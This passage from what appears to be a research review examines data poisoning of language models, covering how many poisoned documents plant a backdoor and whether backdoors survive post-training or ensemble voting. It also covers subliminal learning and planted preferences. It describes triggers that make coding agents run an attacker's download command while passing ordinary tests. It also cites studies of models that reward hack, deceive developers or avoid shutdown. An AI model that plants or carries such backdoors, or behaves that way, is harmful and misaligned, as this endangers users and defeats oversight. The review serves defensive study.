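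The members of an ensemble may share their pretraining and differ only in later training, since pretraining is the most expensive part. Hu and colleagues measured what happens to a backdoor during that later training. They trained their poisoned Qwen3 models, with three seeds at each of three sizes, into command-line agents in three stages, using only clean data.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers. It used about 135,000 examples, half of them on command-line work and half on general tasks, plus about 15,000 examples of safe replies. The next stage, preference training, used about 9,400 pairs of safety-related answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the agents practised on 200 command-line tasks whose results a program could check.

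The researchers tested whether the agents still produced the attacker's download command after either of two triggers, one a rare string and the other ordinary text that a user's request might contain. For each trigger, the agent tried about 1,000 prompts 32 times each. The first three columns count a prompt as a success if at least one of the 32 tries produced the command, and the last column counts every try separately. All figures are averages over three seeds.

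| Model and trigger | After fine-tuning, 32 tries | After preference training, 32 tries | After reinforcement learning, 32 tries | Final agent, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, ordinary text | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion, ordinary text | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion, ordinary text | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6 billion, rare string | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
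| 1.7 billion, rare string | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion, rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Preference training and reinforcement learning made very little difference. The largest change between one stage and the next was about four percentage points, much smaller than the gaps between seeds. Hu and colleagues suggest that the attack worked better on larger models because those models are better at retaining a rare association through later training.

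The two triggers are hard to compare because they appeared in different kinds of requests. Downloading a script would be out of place in the requests containing the rare string, which involved files, logs and similar jobs, but much less surprising in those containing the ordinary text, which were requests to set up software. This difference may explain some of the gap between 92.7 and 10.5 percent.

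Ordinary testing would not have exposed either backdoor. Without the trigger, the agents with these backdoors produced the command on at most 0.06 percent of tries after post-training. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3 percent for an unpoisoned model.

If five of the largest agents voted independently, each giving the command at the single-try rate of 50.9 percent, a majority would give it on about 52 percent of triggered requests, and the five would disagree on about 94 percent. With five 1.7-billion-parameter agents, whose single-try rate is 10.9 percent, a majority would give the command on only about 1 percent of triggered requests.

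Assuming independence probably makes the ensemble look safer than it is. If every prompt were equally risky, even the 4-billion-parameter agent with the lowest single-try rate, 37.2 percent, would almost always produce the command at least once in 32 tries. But between 3 and 12 percent of the prompts, depending on the seed, never produced it in 32 tries, so other prompts must have produced it more often than average. If the same prompts are risky for every seed, the agents would all produce the command on those prompts more often than the calculation implies. Hu and colleagues don't report whether the risky prompts are the same across seeds.

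The dose was also very large. In five extra runs, Hu and colleagues used only 250 poisoned documents, which was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. The attack success rate in the final agents was 0.0 percent at all three model sizes, even with 32 tries. Each run used one seed, but together they suggest that a backdoor that triggers a complicated action needs far more poison than one that triggers gibberish, at least if it is to survive into a finished agent.

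### Behaviours that persisted and behaviours that did not

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether later training removes a backdoor. The broadest comparison of behaviours is *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), in which Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted different behaviours in different models. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned. They then gave the models clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

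Three of the four behaviours persisted. The first was producing gibberish after a trigger, which poisoned models did on up to 100 percent of prompts. The second was repeating the private text in the prompt. With up to ten tries per prompt, poisoned models above 1 billion parameters leaked more of that text than clean models did under a hand-written attack. The third, which had no trigger, was a preference for one side in 100 comparisons, half between products and half between facts. Complying with harmful requests after a trigger did not persist. Poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones, but the trigger often made their answers incoherent, so the poisoning still had some effect.

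Zhang and colleagues call a behaviour persistent if it has any measurable effect compared with clean models, which is a low threshold. They also seem to have trained only one model for each combination of behaviour, dose and size, so their results don't measure variation between seeds.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the gibberish attack at lower doses and found a clear effect even when poison made up 0.001 percent of the corpus, or about 1 million tokens. That is only about two and a half times the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor survives post-training, but this result makes it plausible that it would, perhaps with a somewhat larger dose.

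Souly and colleagues tested whether later training removes their English-to-German backdoor. They fine-tuned poisoned copies of Pythia on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers. The attack success rate, counting one try per prompt, fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the backdoor came from fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30 percent, but not to zero.

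This test strongly favoured the defender, because the later training taught the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to train against. When the researchers instead continued Pythia's pretraining on ordinary clean text, the backdoor faded slowly over more than 1,700 batches. Training on the German questions had removed it in 250 much smaller batches.

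Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, also found that later training can switch off a backdoor. During fine-tuning, not pretraining, they trained three Qwen3 models and a Llama model, with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests when given a trigger. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples that taught refusal (2 percent) was enough to make the models comply on more than 90 percent of triggered prompts. Preference training on clean data then cut that rate to near zero at every model size, with either of two common methods. They describe the backdoor as deactivated, not eliminated, so a rate of zero doesn't prove that it is gone from the weights.

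A planted preference gave a more mixed result. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of five sizes on data that included text favouring one company over a competitor, using three pairs of companies. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the chosen company, and compared that rate with the rate for a clean model of the same size. The table shows the difference when poison made up 0.1 percent of the corpus.

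| Parameters | Shift after pretraining | Shift after clean fine-tuning | Share of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

Models of every size learned the preference about equally, but fine-tuning removed more of it from larger models. At the two lower doses, the largest model kept a somewhat greater share of its initial shift, about 18 to 21 percent, though that initial shift was smaller or similar. The remaining shifts in the two largest models are only a few points, and clean models varied between about 51 and 57 percent after fine-tuning, so some of the remaining shift may be noise.

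Graf et al. and Zhang et al. may not disagree about preferences, because a shift of two or three points could count as persistence under Zhang et al.'s definition if it was real.

### Why the results differ

Sorting the results by what the later training taught removes much of the conflict.

| Planted behaviour | Study | Did later training directly oppose it? | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a download command | Hu and colleagues | No | Nearly all of it |
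| Gibberish | Zhang and colleagues | No | Up to 100% success |
| Repeating the prompt | Zhang and colleagues | No | A clear effect above 1 billion parameters |
| Preference between companies | Graf and colleagues | Probably not | 4% to 40% of the shift |
| Complying with harmful requests | Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
| Complying with harmful requests | Sanderson and colleagues | Yes | Near zero |
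| Switching to German | Souly and colleagues | Yes | Near zero in Pythia |

Safety training contains many examples of refusing harmful requests, so it directly counteracts a backdoor that makes a model comply with them. It contains few or no examples relevant to a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish or a particular command after a trigger, so it does little to correct the weights behind those behaviours.

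Later training can nearly eliminate a backdoor even when it doesn't oppose the backdoor's behaviour. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the start of fine-tuning, then continued with up to 100,000 clean examples unrelated to harmful requests. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. Hu and colleagues' agents made five passes over a similar number of clean examples and kept their backdoor. Dose is a likely reason, since those agents had learned from far more poisoned documents, spread over the whole of pretraining. The stage at which the poison entered may also matter, but no experiment here varied the stage while holding the dose and behaviour fixed.

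Souly and colleagues note that the "sleeper agent" researchers planted backdoors by fine-tuning and found that they survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering. But Sanderson and colleagues found that backdoors did not survive in models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. Either model size or private reasoning may explain the difference.

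The effect of model size is the hardest part to reconcile. The download command survived better in larger models, but the preference for a company survived worse. A smaller dose of poison cannot explain the second result, because Graf and colleagues trained larger models on more text. At the same 0.1 percent poisoning rate, their largest model saw about 20 times as many poisoned tokens as their smallest. Larger models may learn more from all their training, including the later training. They would then retain a planted behaviour better if later training didn't affect it, and lose it faster if later training did, as training to give helpful and balanced answers might for a preference between companies. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it directly. The studies also covered different model sizes, and Graf and colleagues' largest model was smaller than two of the three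 sizes that Hu and colleagues used.

For an ensemble built on one pretrained model, the most useful experiment would be to give a poisoned model several kinds of clean post-training and test whether the resulting models still share the backdoor. Hu, Zhang and Graf each used essentially one recipe for all their models. Different recipes might remove the backdoor from only some members, which would make the members disagree. But most developers train their assistants to refuse the same well-known kinds of harmful request, and few would think to train against an arbitrary response to an unknown trigger, so their recipes would tend to leave the same backdoors in place.

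## Why do separately trained networks learn the same hidden rule?

Separately trained networks learn the same hidden rule mainly because the rule holds in the text they were all trained on. Any network that can learn rare patterns will tend to learn it. This explanation fits most results so far, but it doesn't cover everything that happens in real training. For example, it leaves out a recent finding that adding clean data can create a backdoor.

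### A trigger is a feature of the data

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that a trigger is just another feature, a property that an input either has or lacks. "Contains a red square", a possible trigger, is a feature of a photograph just as "contains cat ears" is. The paper also argues that no test can separate planted patterns from natural ones without some assumption about what natural data or attacks look like. This challenges the many defences that treat planted examples as outliers.

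They give two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels correct. Networks trained on these pictures were then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. An unpoisoned collection might also happen to contain many cats in hats. The second example involves no poisoning. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", behaviour that most definitions of a backdoor would cover.

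The argument doesn't make detection hopeless, since a defender can make assumptions. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, and their definition of strength is useful here because it counts examples. Let g(k) be the average output of trained networks on inputs with the feature, when exactly k of the training examples had it. The feature's strength at k is the effect of one more example:

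s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

By this definition, a rare dog breed is a strong feature because a few photographs quickly improve recognition of it, while "sky" is a weak one. To estimate the strength of a trigger, the researchers added a red square and a false label to 1 percent of CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the altered dataset. Strength is an average over these separately trained networks, so it describes the data and the training method more than any one network. The average could still be high if a minority of networks missed the trigger.

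### Backdoors that nobody planted

If triggers are ordinary features, clean datasets should contain some by accident, and networks trained on the same dataset should share them. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 of these natural backdoors in 56 publicly available models that others had trained normally, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9 percent of the image produced the same wrong answer on 94 percent of the test images.

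To find the cause, Tao and colleagues computed four triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks with different architectures, then tried them on other architectures trained on the same data. Most worked on more than 70 percent of the test images. The weakest worked on only about half of the images in three of the networks, which is still well above the 10 percent expected by chance. They conclude that natural backdoors come mainly from the dataset and less from the architecture or training procedure.

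This is good evidence for a shared cause, but somewhat weaker evidence that the cause is the dataset. The networks were all convolutional, so they shared more than their training images. The search also kept only triggers that already worked on three networks, which favours triggers that transfer.

### Room for an extra rule

A network also needs enough spare capacity to learn the rule without getting worse at its ordinary task. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove a version of this for classifiers that choose between two labels. They define memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a classifier could label in any way while still labelling ordinary inputs correctly. A backdoor is impossible if the capacity for a given family of triggers is zero, but some trigger in the family will work if it is one or more.

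For example, suppose a linear classifier takes inputs with 1,000 dimensions, but ordinary data vary in only 100 of them. The weights for the other 900 directions have no effect on ordinary inputs, so the capacity is at least 900, and an attacker can use any of those directions as a trigger. In another example, ordinary data fill the whole space and the capacity is zero.

The proof also gives a number of planted examples that is enough for the attack. Up to a constant factor, it is

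m = (1/ε) × (V + log(1/δ)),

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, δ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of models is. The number of clean examples does not appear. Four years before Souly and colleagues' experiment, then, theory already allowed for a backdoor that needs a fixed number of planted examples.

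The formula estimates that number poorly. V is enormous for a large neural network and grows with its size, so the formula gives far more than 250 documents and wrongly implies that larger models need more. The proof also assumes a learner that fits every training example perfectly, which a language model doesn't do when it passes once through a web corpus. The condition itself is still useful for an ensemble. Large networks of any design have plenty of spare capacity, so a network with a different design will probably still have room for a backdoor.

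### A toy model of the evidence

The following calculation is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a learner compares two accounts of the corpus, one with ordinary patterns only and one that adds the hidden rule. It starts with very low odds on the extra rule and updates them after each document. With logarithms to base 2, so that the unit is the bit,

log-odds of the hidden rule = −C + nG.

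C measures how unlikely the hidden rule is under the learner's prior. The number of documents containing the trigger is n, and G is how many bits better the rule predicts each of them. If the rule makes the planted response 2⁶⁰ times as probable, G is 60 bits.

Suppose the rule takes 10,000 bits to describe and saves 60 bits on each poisoned document. Including the rule then gives a shorter total description once there are at least 167 poisoned documents (10,000/60, rounded up). Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they have the same probability with or without the rule, and the threshold is the same for a million clean documents or a trillion.

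| Planted documents | Log-odds of the hidden rule |
|---|---|
| 100 | −4,000 bits |
| 167 | +20 bits |
| 250 | +5,000 bits |
| 500 | +20,000 bits |

The model's threshold falls between the 100 documents that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment and the 250 that worked, but this match is not evidence for the model, because its numbers are invented. The model does give a reason why different networks would learn the same rule. Seed and architecture change how many bits a network needs to represent the rule. If the members of an ensemble needed between 8,000 and 14,000 bits, their thresholds would range from 134 to 234 documents. With 180 planted documents, only some members would learn the rule. With 250, all of them would, because every member trains on the same planted documents and 250 exceeds the highest threshold.

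### Count for a trigger, share for a preference

The toy model makes two predictions. Whether a network learns a triggered rule should depend on the number of planted documents and not on their share of the corpus. A preference without a trigger should depend on share, because ordinary text on the same subject then counts against it. If m clean documents each count H bits against the preference, it wins when

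n > (C + mH)/G.

Suppose the corpus has 100,000 clean documents about a company, and each counts 6 bits against a planted preference for its rival. With the same cost and gain as before, the attacker needs 10,167 planted documents to instill the preference. With 1,000,000 clean documents, the attacker needs 100,167. Once the corpus is large, the attacker needs about one planted document for every ten clean ones on the subject.

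Souly and colleagues' finding that a backdoor needs a near-constant number of poisoned examples supports the first prediction, as does *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026). In its 161 fine-tuning runs, whether a model learned the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples and, near the threshold, on the random seed. Clean data kept the behaviour from appearing without its trigger. The second prediction has less support, although an online post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, reports a planted preference that depended on the percentage of poisoned data, not the number of poisoned examples.

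The toy model doesn't explain how training finds the rule. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives the learned weights exactly for a single artificial neuron whose output has a linear part and a squared part. The squared part gets a weight of zero on clean data, but poisoned examples give it a weight that grows with the square of the trigger's strength (how far the trigger shifts an input), so it detects the trigger. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changes.

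The detector makes the attack much easier. When poison becomes 10,000 times rarer, a purely linear model needs a trigger 100 times as strong to keep the same success rate, but the neuron with the squared part needs one only 10 times as strong. In a test on handwritten digits with 1 percent of one class poisoned, the same trigger worked 97 percent of the time with the squared part and 15 percent without it.

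Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the near-constant count, but it is only a partial explanation. Their formula depends on the poisoned share of the data, so adding clean data still makes the attack harder, only more slowly. This is probably because their clean examples vary in every direction, including the trigger's, which limits how strongly the neuron can respond to the trigger. A trigger string that appears in no clean document wouldn't face that limit.

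### Where the toy model fails

Souly and colleagues found that backdoors fade when training continues on clean text. In the toy model, a learned backdoor should never fade, because clean documents add nothing. But a real network uses the same weights for many purposes instead of storing the evidence for each rule separately. Updates that improve predictions on clean text can therefore gradually disturb the weights behind the backdoor, with no new planted documents to restore them.

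A single running total also can't describe how backdoors fade. Souly and colleagues planted the same backdoor using three different mixtures of poison, trained until each version worked nearly every time, then continued training on clean text. One version faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. At some point in between, the two had the same success rate, but they then faded differently.

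The toy model also predicts a much sharper threshold than real networks have. At 60 bits per document, one more document can take the rule from very unlikely to almost certain. But Hu and colleagues' largest agents produced the planted command on only some tries, which doesn't look like the all-or-nothing result the toy model predicts.

### Clean data that creates a backdoor

The toy model is hardest to reconcile with an experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned small models on planted examples that had little effect alone. Adding clean examples of the same kind of task, without the trigger, made the backdoor appear. In the table, the two language-model results are for Qwen3-8B, and the last row is for a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

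| Planted behaviour | Planted examples | Clean examples added | Success with poison alone | Success with clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Reading other digits as 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The German result is the strangest, because none of the training examples contained German. The planted examples were only lists of numbers, written by a copy of the model that had been instructed to answer in German. Earlier work had shown that such lists can pass a trait to another model that starts from the same weights. Every planted prompt included a certain user name, while the clean prompts had other names or none. After training on the mixture, the model used German to answer most questions that mentioned the name, and English to answer all questions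 that didn't.

Longer training doesn't explain the change. The same number of training steps on the planted lists alone produced no German, and 20 times as many planted lists produced at most 4 percent. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the effect in all nine settings tested. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions also eliminated it.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data settle an ambiguity. In the planted examples, the name and the number task always occur together, so either could be linked to German. Fine-tuning tends to link the behaviour to the task, which is the larger signal, and an ordinary question that includes the name then has no effect. Clean number tasks without the name break the link with the task and leave the name. In their simple regression model, the share of the trait that appears after the trigger is

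L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of planted and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean tasks resemble the planted ones. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 planted examples, L is about 3 percent without clean data and 76 percent with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

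With unlimited matching clean data, L approaches 1/(1 + c/nₚ), which depends only on the number of planted examples. This may reconcile the finding with Souly and colleagues' result. A web corpus already contains a lot of clean text resembling the planted documents, so the contrast is probably there from the start and only the number of planted documents matters.

The toy model can also explain this if it includes a third explanation of the data, a broad rule that the behaviour occurs whenever the task does. Suppose the broad rule takes 2,000 bits and the triggered rule still takes 10,000. Planted examples support both equally, so the broad rule stays 8,000 bits ahead. If each clean example of the task counts 60 bits against the broad rule, 134 of them put the triggered rule ahead. But neither this version nor the regression model explains why about 50,000 planted lists were enough to create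 the German backdoor in another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, without any clean data.

In the digit experiment, the clean data made the backdoor work on more digits, so "creating" a backdoor also overstates its effect. The poisoned images were of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label 7. With or without clean data, the network almost always classified new patched images of those digits as 7. The clean data extended the backdoor to 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never had the patch in training.

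The effect was much smaller for a harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of gaming a test, each with a system prompt that asked the model to do so. With that prompt, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time after training on the planted examples alone, and 15.7 percent when they made up a fifth of the data. Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning in language models, mostly with a method that trains a small set of added weights, so the effect may differ in pretraining.

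If it does occur more widely, two members of an ensemble could train on the same planted examples but turn out differently because their clean data differs. A developer who tested a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could also find no backdoor, then create one by mixing the batch into a larger dataset.

### The same behaviour through different mechanisms

Two networks with the same backdoor may compute it in different ways. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 small networks that learned to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100 percent accurate, but the smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), pairs of networks with different training histories reached matching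 accuracy but kept different internal representations and disagreed on about 3 percent of predictions.

Separately trained networks can differ in the algorithm they learn or only in how they implement it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews work in which small changes to the settings and starting weights led networks to learn different algorithms for the same kind of arithmetic. It also describes tasks on which every network learned the same algorithm but represented it differently. In *MINAR* (2026), networks with different starting weights found shortest paths using circuits that worked identically but contained different neurons. Small language models can be more alike. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), models trained from four different seeds had very similar large-scale structure, though some parts of it developed differently.

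For backdoors, the closest evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of language models. During pretraining, its developers planted harmless triggers that make the models switch from English to French or German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, in versions with about 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. In each model, between three and six of the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger were also among the ten that mattered most for ordinary output in the same language, far more than chance would give. The models also recognised the trigger at a similar stage, in the first quarter of their layers, which suggests that all three sizes use broadly the same mechanism.

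The backdoor in the 8-billion-parameter model may not simply reuse the model's ordinary language mechanisms. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify the language from the model's internal activity. Through most of the middle and later layers, the classifiers labelled triggered text as English, although disrupting the trigger's signal in those layers stopped the switch to French. The signal became recognisably French only at the last layer. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that it travels along a different direction from ordinary French, but they also found that the direction for ordinary French is poorly defined in many of the middle and later layers.

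Each study either compared models of different sizes or examined one model closely, so neither establishes whether two models trained on the same poisoned corpus from different random seeds would process the trigger the same way. An ensemble vote wouldn't reveal any such difference, because it compares only the models' answers.

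## Can planted data give every model the same hidden goal or preference?

Most of the backdoors described so far make a model give one fixed response, such as gibberish or a particular command. An implanted goal has to affect many different outputs, including answers on subjects that weren't in the planted text. Researchers have given models from five families the same planted preference, but mainly by fine-tuning them on wholly poisoned data, which an outsider who plants web pages can't do. There is less evidence for planted behaviours that are closer to a real goal, and nobody appears to have planted a goal that several models make plans to achieve.

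### Beliefs

The simplest case is a belief about a product or company. Zhang et al. and Graf et al. both planted such preferences during pretraining, although clean fine-tuning removed most of the shift that Graf et al. measured. Neither study tested whether the preference affects what the model does or learns later.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) planted a belief about AI training in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained the model further on about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens), mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The documents presented it as acceptable to reward hack, that is, to pass a task's automatic checks without really doing the task. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favourably, and it kept this view in debates and under hostile prompts.

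The planted belief worsened a known side effect of reward hacking that the researchers had hoped it would prevent. Models that learn to reward hack during reinforcement learning can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, but a training prompt that permits the hacking largely prevents this. On a combined misalignment score, the four runs with the belief ended between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without it.

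In another test, the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views that the model had not previously associated with it. Models that then learned to hack did express those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that planted documents can add a new association but do not easily override an existing one. So every model in an ensemble could state the same planted belief without the belief changing its behaviour as the attacker wanted.

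### Subliminal learning

A model can acquire a general preference, not just a fixed response, from data that have nothing to do with that preference. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes and uses the same set-up. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love owls and have it write sequences of numbers. They discard any output that refers to the preference, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then tends to name owls. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes computer code or step-by-step reasoning.

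The trait mostly did not transfer between different models. According to *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an online post about later experiments, the original study found some transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but none between model families.

Cloud and colleagues explained this with an argument about shared starting weights, which a simplified version can illustrate. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights, and that one small training step gives the teacher the trait by changing its weights by Δ_T. The student then trains to match the teacher's outputs on some unrelated input. For small changes, their outputs on that input differ by JΔ_T, where the matrix J holds the effect of each weight on each output. If training reduces the squared difference, the student's first step is

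Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T,

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length is never negative, so the student's first step can't go against the teacher's change for any input. The teacher's step went in the direction that lowers the loss on the trait fastest. Any small step partly in that direction also lowers that loss, even if the input was only a list of numbers.

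The argument fails if the student has different starting weights. The gap between the two models' outputs then reflects every difference between them, and the trait is a tiny part of that. A weight in one network also has no particular relation to the weight in the same position in the other. So copying the teacher's number sequences more closely doesn't necessarily bring the student closer to the teacher's animal preference.

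Real students take many steps and usually see only the teacher's chosen words, so the algebra helps explain the effect but doesn't guarantee it. Blank and colleagues found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like a single vector added to the teacher's internal activity, and that fine-tuning gives the student a closely aligned vector. When they undid the student's change along that vector, more than half of the trait disappeared. They argue that the traces in the numbers have little effect on other models because those models represent the same concept along different directions.

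An ensemble of separately pretrained models should therefore resist this kind of poison. If an attacker generated the numbers with a copy of one member, the other members would mostly not acquire the hidden trait, and their answers would differ from the poisoned member's.

Later work suggests that this protection is good but incomplete. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, where they could control what teacher and student had in common. To get pairs that differed only in starting weights, they had to retrain two models, because the published versions turned out to have the same starting weights. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the trait. The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, and the typical increase among only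 those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
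| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer does occur between separately initialised models, since more students exceeded every control than chance would explain. But it is usually tiny. Among the students in the fourth row that showed the effect, the typical rise was less than one percentage point, though the largest was 61. The strongest transfers between Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Transfer weakened less in the OLMo family, where the median rise fell from 9.6 points for the same model to 2.5 for models with different starting weights and a different corpus.

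Starting weights mattered much less when students learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for every next token. A preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, which included some larger models. This result matters for developers who train one model to copy another, but it is weak evidence about planted web pages, which contain no probabilities.

### Preferences that cross model families

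Preferences spread between model families much better through ordinary prose than through numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a Gemma model with a planted liking for a place, leader or religion wrote short answers to general questions. Qwen, OLMo and Gemma models trained on these answers all acquired the liking, and Gemma was no more susceptible than the others.

Some students came to prefer something close to the target. Models trained on the pro-Stalin answers often named Lenin, and one set of pro-Catholic answers led to a preference for Eastern Orthodoxy. This suggests that the data pushed the models towards a region of related ideas. It also supported commenters on the post who objected to calling the effect subliminal learning. The answers still contained faint associations with the target, which any model that has learned which ideas go together could pick up, whereas the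 numbers in the original experiments held traces that were mostly specific to one model. I find the objection convincing, and it matters for ensembles because different starting weights block only the model-specific traces.

In *Phantom Transfer*, a larger study published in February 2026, Draganov, Dur and colleagues planted a liking for one of four targets (Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom) in GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B, using 52,000 fine-tuning examples written by either Gemma or GPT-4.1. They asked each model for its favourites in 50 wordings and counted how often it named the target or, on a looser measure, something closely related. The liking took hold in nearly every combination, while models trained on clean data scored near zero. Filtering the data did not reliably prevent it.

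They later repeated the test on three more models with 20,000 examples each. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Liking for Reagan | Liking for Catholicism | Either liking after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% | 0% |

All three models acquired both preferences, but no model was consistently the most susceptible. If the models voted on these questions and answered independently, a majority would choose Reagan about 73 percent of the time and Catholicism about 21 percent. All three would choose Reagan about 4 percent of the time. The main experiment had one run for each combination of writer, student and target, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation in susceptibility comes from the model and how much from the seed.

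The strength of the preference depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number, as the toy model in the previous section predicts for a preference without a trigger. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000. This makes the attack much harder for an outsider. Unless stated otherwise, every example in these fine-tuning sets was poisoned. Nobody knows whether the same faint associations would have any effect if they made up a tiny part of a pretraining corpus.

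Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations between wording and subjects during pretraining, which would let the same text influence them all in the same way. The steering vectors that explain subliminal learning did not explain this effect well. When the researchers used them to produce the training text, the preference usually transferred less than 20 percent of the time, even though the text expressed it openly. The mechanism is still unknown.

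### Text about AI and the way models behave

Pretraining text can also shift a model's general disposition. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

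| Text about AI in the corpus | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the added text | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The harmful text had a small effect that did not extend to new scenarios, but the benign text had a large effect that did. Some of the benefit remained after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the benign text chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The model trained on the harmful text also ended up behaving better than the ordinary one, although some other schedules for adding harmful text left a lasting increase in misalignment.

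The study added about 5.5 billion tokens of text, a very large amount by the standards of an outside attacker and more than 10,000 times as much as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Each condition had only one pretraining run, which took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so the study can't show how much the result varies between seeds. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a similar result for a narrower behaviour: documents stating that language models reward hack more, or less, made models do so.

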